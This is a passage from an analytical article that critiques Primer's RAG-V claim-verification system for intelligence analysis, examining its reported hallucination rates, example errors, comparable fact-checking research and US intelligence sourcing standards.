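Primer's first prototype took more than a minute, but the company had cut this to about 4 seconds by July 2024. *RAG-V* (2024) attributes the speedup to checking claims in parallel, saying that four claims take 40 seconds to check in turn and 4 seconds to check together. But running four checks at once can make them at most four times faster, which would still take about 10 seconds. Primer's July post also credits inference triage, so a smaller model may be handling the easy claims. If so, RAG-V's accuracy depends partly on that model,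 and Primer has not explained how it decides which claims are easy.

### FActScore and other checkers

Bohannon's Army paper compares the checking step to a technique from the Allen Institute for AI and links to its source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had proposed a way to score long answers by splitting them into "atomic facts", which are much the same as Primer's claims. For an answer $y$ with a list of facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

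$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%. Perplexity's supported sentences were about as likely to have a citation (36.0%) as its unsupported ones (37.6%), which is a good argument for checking each claim against its citation, as RAG-V does.

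But FActScore measures a model's average accuracy, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, while RAG-V has to get individual verdicts right. The best automatic versions of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but labelling facts at random came within 8.3 points of ChatGPT's score while getting about half the labels wrong. In RAG-V, every wrong verdict either lets an unsupported statement through or triggers a needless rewrite. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting facts that the source did not support. Models have improved a great deal since then, as Primer pointed out, but the good average scores in FActScore are not evidence that RAG-V's individual verdicts are reliable.

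FActScore also assumes that the source does not contradict itself, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. Intelligence reports often contradict each other. RAG-V partly avoids the problem by checking a claim only against the sources it cites, but a claim can then pass even if another retrieved document contradicts it. Neither method penalizes an answer for leaving out something important.

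Primer's contribution to verification seems to lie more in making the checks fast and adding automatic correction than in the basic idea, although the sponsored post in Breaking Defense called its verification stage novel. Six months before Primer described RAG-V publicly, Willison (2024), a software developer, had written about WikiChat, a research system that checks an answer's facts against Wikipedia before showing it to the user. Google sells a similar check, and Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* specifies that a claim with only partial support counts as unsupported.

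### Four claims about British special forces

Bohannon's paper demonstrates the splitting step with the question of whether UK special forces are operating in Ukraine. The system retrieves two news items. One, from April 2023, concerns leaked US military documents. The other, from April 2024, concerns an allegation by the FSB, Russia's security service, about a failed landing on a sandbar in the Black Sea. The generated answer contains four claims, two for each source:

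| Claim in the answer | What the cited source reports | Verdict a sound check should give |
|---|---|---|
| US documents with information about UK special forces in Ukraine leaked | The same | Yes |
| The documents indicate that up to 50 UK special forces personnel may have been in Ukraine in 2023 | As many as 50 deployed, with some present in February and March | Yes |
| The FSB alleges that it caught British special forces in a failed operation | The FSB alleges that it caught a senior figure in the Ukrainian naval special forces | No |
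| Britain's Defence Ministry has not responded | No response as of 12 April 2024 | Yes, as of that date |

The third claim contains a serious error. The source accuses British forces of helping the Ukrainians land, but the only prisoner it mentions is Ukrainian. Russia announcing the capture of British soldiers would be far more serious. The mistake is easy to miss because the FSB, the British special forces and an arrest all appear in the source, so a checker that mostly looked for matching words would probably accept it.

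If RAG-V works as described, it should reject the third claim, explain that the captive was Ukrainian, and have the second sentence rewritten. Neither Bohannon's paper nor the September 2024 blog post where the example first appeared gives a verdict on any of the four claims. The error may have been deliberate. A week before that post, Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) had used the same two sources and challenged readers to find an inconsistency planted in the text. But the later post and the Army paper contain no such challenge, and both go straight on to the advantages of checking claims in parallel.

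## Testing the claims about hallucination and traceability

A single bad example would matter little if RAG-V removed nearly all errors on average. Primer has published several figures on this since July 2024, in blog posts, Bohannon's Army paper and the Breaking Defense article. Two more come from a press release carried in IC News' *Primer launches AI platform enhancements* and an undated product sheet, Primer's *RAG-Verification*.

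| Date | Stated result | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | About 95% of errors corrected on the first attempt | Primer, blog |
| 12 September 2024 | Hallucination rate cut "in half" compared with standard RAG | Primer, blog |
| 14 October 2024 | "Near-zero" hallucination rates and 99.9% accuracy | IC News, press release |
| December 2024 | From 5–10% to 0.1% | Breaking Defense, sponsored article |
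| Undated | From about 10% to 0.1% | Bohannon, Army paper |
| Undated | From 9% to 0.3% with GPT-4o, and "as much as 100X" | Primer, product sheet |

The product sheet claims a reduction of "as much as" a factor of 100, but the fall it reports, from 9% to 0.3%, is a factor of 30. A Primer marketing page, GovExec's *Make Large Language Models Work*, repeats the factor of 100 without the "as much as".

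The July and September figures would be consistent if RAG-V found only about half of all errors and corrected 95% of those. But Primer also wrote in July that RAG-V caught the vast majority of errors. The change from September to October is even harder to explain, because halving a 10% error rate leaves 5%, which would have had to fall fiftyfold in about a month to reach 0.1%. Primer may have changed the software, the test questions or its way of counting.

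Comparing the figures requires knowing which questions and documents Primer used, how many answers it tested, who judged them, and whether each rate counts answers or claims. Primer has published almost none of this. The judge is especially important. In July, Primer wrote that it knew GPT-4's error rate because it had built an automated fact-checking pipeline. If the same pipeline judged the corrected answers, a very low rate was almost guaranteed, because RAG-V keeps rewriting an answer until every claim passes. Any error the pipeline could not detect would have counted as correct.

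### Answers, claims and sample size

Bohannon described the problem to Breaking Defense as a tool that will "fib one out of every 10 times you ask it a question", which suggests that the 10% counts answers. The rate for individual claims is lower. If an answer contains four claims, each has the same probability $p$ of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.9^{1/4} \approx 0.026$$

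If 10% of four-claim answers contain an error and errors are independent, about 2.6% of claims are wrong. If 10% of claims were wrong instead, about 34% of four-claim answers would contain an error. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misreads a source may get several claims wrong at once. A 10% error rate for answers would then mean that more than 2.6% of claims are wrong.

Comparing a rate per answer with a rate per claim can make a product look better than it is. If Primer's 10% counted answers and its 0.1% counted claims, and each answer made four claims, the final rate would be 0.4% of answers and the improvement would be 25 times rather than 100. Primer's two lowest figures could even be the same result counted in two ways, because 0.1% of claims works out to 0.3% of three-claim answers, but this is only a guess.

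A rate as low as 0.1% also takes a large test to establish. Suppose Primer tested $n$ answers and found no errors. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of this would be $0.999^n$. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, Primer would need

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

That means testing about 3,000 answers without finding an error, assuming the reviewers miss none. If they found one error, the test would need about 4,700 answers. If Primer had tested 1,000 answers and found one error, it could honestly have reported a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could have been almost 0.5%.

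In August 2024, Primer promised a paper on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Three weeks later, it wrote that it had built a benchmark of hand-made errors, sorted into fixed types, and would share more about it "very soon". Neither the paper nor further details about the benchmark seem to have appeared by December 2026.

Other researchers have published similar material. With *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) released their code and a set of faulty RAG answers labelled by type of error. Primer's benchmark would still be useful, because Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that no existing benchmark for hallucination detectors had all the properties they considered necessary, and they counted RAG among the two largest gaps.

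### Hard fails, soft fails and the SBS

Primer divides the errors that RAG-V looks for into hard and soft fails. A hard fail changes what the answer claims. In Primer's example, an answer describes Ukrainian special forces assisting a British operation, but in the source, the British helped the Ukrainians. Primer published RAG-V's error report for this answer, which correctly identifies the reversal. The report is the only public example of RAG-V's output on a serious mistake.

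A soft fail is a claim that the source does not spell out, even if the claim is true. In Bohannon's example, the model describes the FSB as Russia's federal security service, which it learned in training. RAG-V rejects the description because it is not in the retrieved text. Primer prefers this strictness because a model's guess about military jargon is more likely to be wrong than its guess about a famous agency.

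The error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many errors were soft. If most of the original 10% were soft, RAG-V may mainly be removing harmless background. Primer wrote that it tracked the ratio of hard to soft fails, but it did not publish the ratio. A different correction method, *RAC* (2024), separates claims that the documents contradict from claims they do not mention. RAG-V's yes-or-no verdict combines the two, although the explanation beside it may make the difference clear.

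Primer's first example of a soft fail, from September 2024, contains an error that Primer missed. The model's answer refers to "the SBS, Ukraine's special forces", and Primer says the model "correctly infers" this, but the SBS is Britain's Special Boat Service. Arab News' *Russia’s FSB says British special forces operating in Ukraine* (2024) describes it as a special forces regiment of the British navy and quotes the FSB as saying that SBS supervision of the Ukrainian unit showed Britain's direct involvement. Treating the SBS as Ukrainian removes the accusation against Britain, so the answer is a hard fail by Primer's own definition.

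Primer planted an inconsistency in this post without identifying it there. The SBS may be that inconsistency, or it may be a mistake that Primer noticed later. The Army paper reuses much of the post but has the FSB example instead, which would fit either explanation.

Whatever the cause, the example supports strict checking. RAG-V should reject the statement about the SBS because the source does not support it, even if the checker cannot identify the SBS. The example also shows how RAG, like any system that divides documents into passages, can separate an abbreviation from its explanation. Primer's source text closely matches part of SOFX's *FSB Claims British Special Forces Assisting in Ukraine* (2024), whose first sentence identifies the SBS as British. Primer's excerpt begins two paragraphs later.

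### How well language models check claims

To reduce the share of faulty answers from 10% to 0.1%, RAG-V must catch at least 99% of them, even if every rewrite succeeds. Recent tests of other checkers suggest this is very difficult.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), by Do Rosario and Atef of the AI vendor CustomGPT.ai, reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, checked 495 claims against the documents that were supposed to support them. The claims came from 11 public datasets, and human annotators had marked 198 as unsupported. GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of those, or 14.1%. Setting it to reason harder reduced this only to 13.1%. With a sample of 198, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%, but even 10% is ten times the highest rate consistent with Primer's result. A checker that missed 14% of faulty answers would reduce a 10% error rate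 to about 1.4%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to RAG-V. Claims in a benchmark may be harder to check than those in ordinary answers, and some of the human labels may be wrong. The prompt also instructed GPT-6 Astra not to write out its reasoning, whereas RAG-V requires an explanation. Finally, RAG-V checks an answer again after rewriting it, so it can catch errors it missed the first time. But if the only error in an answer passes the first check, RAG-V doesn't rewrite the answer or check it again.

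The same study tested a form of inference triage, which Primer credits for some of RAG-V's speed. A cheap model screened the claims and sent only some of them to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost per thousand claims from $8.93 to $2.92 without reducing the overall accuracy score, but the share of unsupported claims that got through rose from 14.1% to 19.2%. Sending the same proportion of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked about as well, so the cheap model's confidence was not much use for finding its own mistakes. Primer has not published a similar test of RAG-V's triage.

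*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) is the closest published test of the whole process of splitting, checking and rewriting. The test used RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector picked out 916 suspicious answers, of which 740 contained unsupported material. The software then split them into 7,926 claims, and an LLM checked each claim against its source.

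The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims to the human markings. The checker caught 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims, a recall of 85.8%. It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked, so its precision was only 40.1%. Some of those 1,549 may be matching errors, because the matching was approximate. Still, the repair step edited 83.5% of the answers that contained no marked errors.

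Next, they compared three repairs: deleting a failed claim, replacing it with text from the source, or having an LLM rewrite it. One claim gave a woman's arrest date and said she could face 15 years in prison, but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the prison term. Overall, deletion removed more errors but preserved only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting, which supports Primer's objection that deletion can leave an answer incomplete.

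The measured benefit of rewriting depended heavily on which of three LLMs judged the answers. The share of answers labelled as having unsupported content fell by 28.4 percentage points, to 65.2%, with Qwen 2.5 as the judge, by 20.9 points, to 70.5%, with Llama 3.1, and by just 1.5 points, to 97.7%, with Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was probably too strict, since it labelled about 99% of the original answers faulty, while human annotators labelled only 81% faulty. Because results can vary this much with the judge, Primer's figures mean little until the company identifies the one it used.

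RAG-V may do much better than this pipeline, which used older, smaller models and did not repeat the process until the answer passed. But it would have to do far better to remove 99% of faulty answers, as Primer reports, because rewriting in this pipeline removed less than a third even by the most favorable judge's count.

Claim splitting can introduce errors too. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a method for extracting claims, addresses the problem that poorly extracted claims make a check less reliable. If Primer's software turned "the FSB alleges that it caught a Ukrainian officer" into "a Ukrainian officer was caught", the checker would test a stronger statement than the one in the answer. The checker could also miss an error if the software left out the faulty detail when splitting the claims. Primer has given no error rate for this step.

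### Error rates in current systems

Primer's baseline of 5 to 10% comes from models of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leading models of late 2026 do not seem to have a comparable published rate. If newer models make fewer mistakes, RAG-V has fewer to correct. Bohannon expected error rates to keep falling as LLMs improved.

Rates also vary greatly with the material. In the RAGTruth test set, people found unsupported content in 943 of 2,700 answers (35%), according to Mulakkayala and colleagues. Those answers don't indicate how current models perform, but they show that a rate of 5 to 10% is not a fixed property of RAG.

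A more recent paper, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026), tests a system that searches trusted sources before the open web, discards irrelevant documents, and checks each claim in its answer. On 650 questions from five benchmarks, its scores for how well the evidence supported its factual answers ranged from 78.8% to 86.4%. The system used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a leading model would probably do better.

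Even with the checks, the system often accepted false premises in questions. For example, an analyst who had read the faulty answer about the FSB might ask when Russia released the captured British soldiers. The correct response is that the documents mention no such soldiers. RAG-V's checker receives the user's question, but Primer has not reported how the checker handles false premises.

### Citations, support and truth

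RAG-V deals only with citations that do not support the statements they are attached to. It does not address false statements that the cited source supports. Primer hasn't explained what it does with a claim that has no citation.

Suppose an analyst asks Delta who caused the collision between the coast guard ship and the fishing boat. Delta retrieves the coast guard's statement blaming the fishermen, but not the report describing a crew member's video that shows the ship turning into the boat. An answer that repeats the coast guard's version and cites the statement would pass RAG-V, although the statement is false and the best evidence is missing. The answer would also pass if Delta had retrieved the report and the LLM had left it out.

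The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing automated checks, called probes, that cover more of this. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from May 2026, describes three checks for each citation. The faithfulness check tests whether the source supports the claim, much as RAG-V does. The completeness check tests whether the text conveys the source's full message, which should catch a quotation that omits an important qualification. The sufficiency check tests whether the source is strong enough for the claim. For example, a single anonymous post might be too weak to establish who caused a collision. NIST has not given error rates for the probes, and they still depend on someone choosing trustworthy reference documents.

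Checking the quality of a source is harder. *VERIRAG* (2025), a method for auditing scientific studies, adds statistical checks because existing RAG systems cannot detect flaws such as selective reporting. There are no equivalent checks for news reports and intercepted messages, and their authors may be trying to deceive the reader.

Bohannon replies that RAG-V isn't meant to establish "capital-T Truth", only whether the cited sources support the text's claims. This limit is reasonable for software, since judging the coast guard's honesty takes knowledge that may not be in any retrieved document. It also lets an analyst see what a report says without opinions generated by the model. Primer's marketing is less careful, as the sponsored article in Breaking Defense says that RAG-V lets warfighters trust AI-generated insights and make time-sensitive decisions with more confidence, but doesn't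 warn that a statement may be false even when its sources support it.

US intelligence analysts have to consider how credible their sources are. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets out the rules in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to use all available relevant information and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. It also says they should describe anything that affects a source's credibility, including its motives, possible bias and possible deception. An analyst writing about the collision would therefore have to point out that the coast guard has an interest in blaming the fishermen.

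ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote that lets a reader find each source, along with a description of the source's quality. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, including where they conflict. Delta's citations and source spans could save analysts time on the endnotes, but nothing Primer has published about RAG-V suggests that it writes the quality descriptions or the summary.

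The directive also tells analysts to cite the most original suitable source. Primer's FSB example would be a poor model for this. The FSB made the accusation, Reuters reported it, and SOFX published a similar account that referred readers to the *Jerusalem Post* for more. RAG-V would accept the SOFX article as support, but an analyst should normally cite Reuters or the FSB's own announcement.

Support checking also works poorly on the conclusions of an intelligence report. ODNI requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own judgments, which often go beyond any single source. An analyst might conclude from five incidents that the coast guard has orders to ram fishing boats, though no document mentions such orders. A strict checker should reject that conclusion. RAG-V is therefore better suited to the factual passages than to the judgments that customers most want from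 analysts.

In December 2024, ODNI issued another standard for citing open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence drawn from publicly available material. According to Federal News Network, it includes instructions for citing generative AI systems, stating whether a source is credible, and limiting agencies' sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Under that standard, an analyst would probably still need to evaluate an answer that has passed RAG-V.
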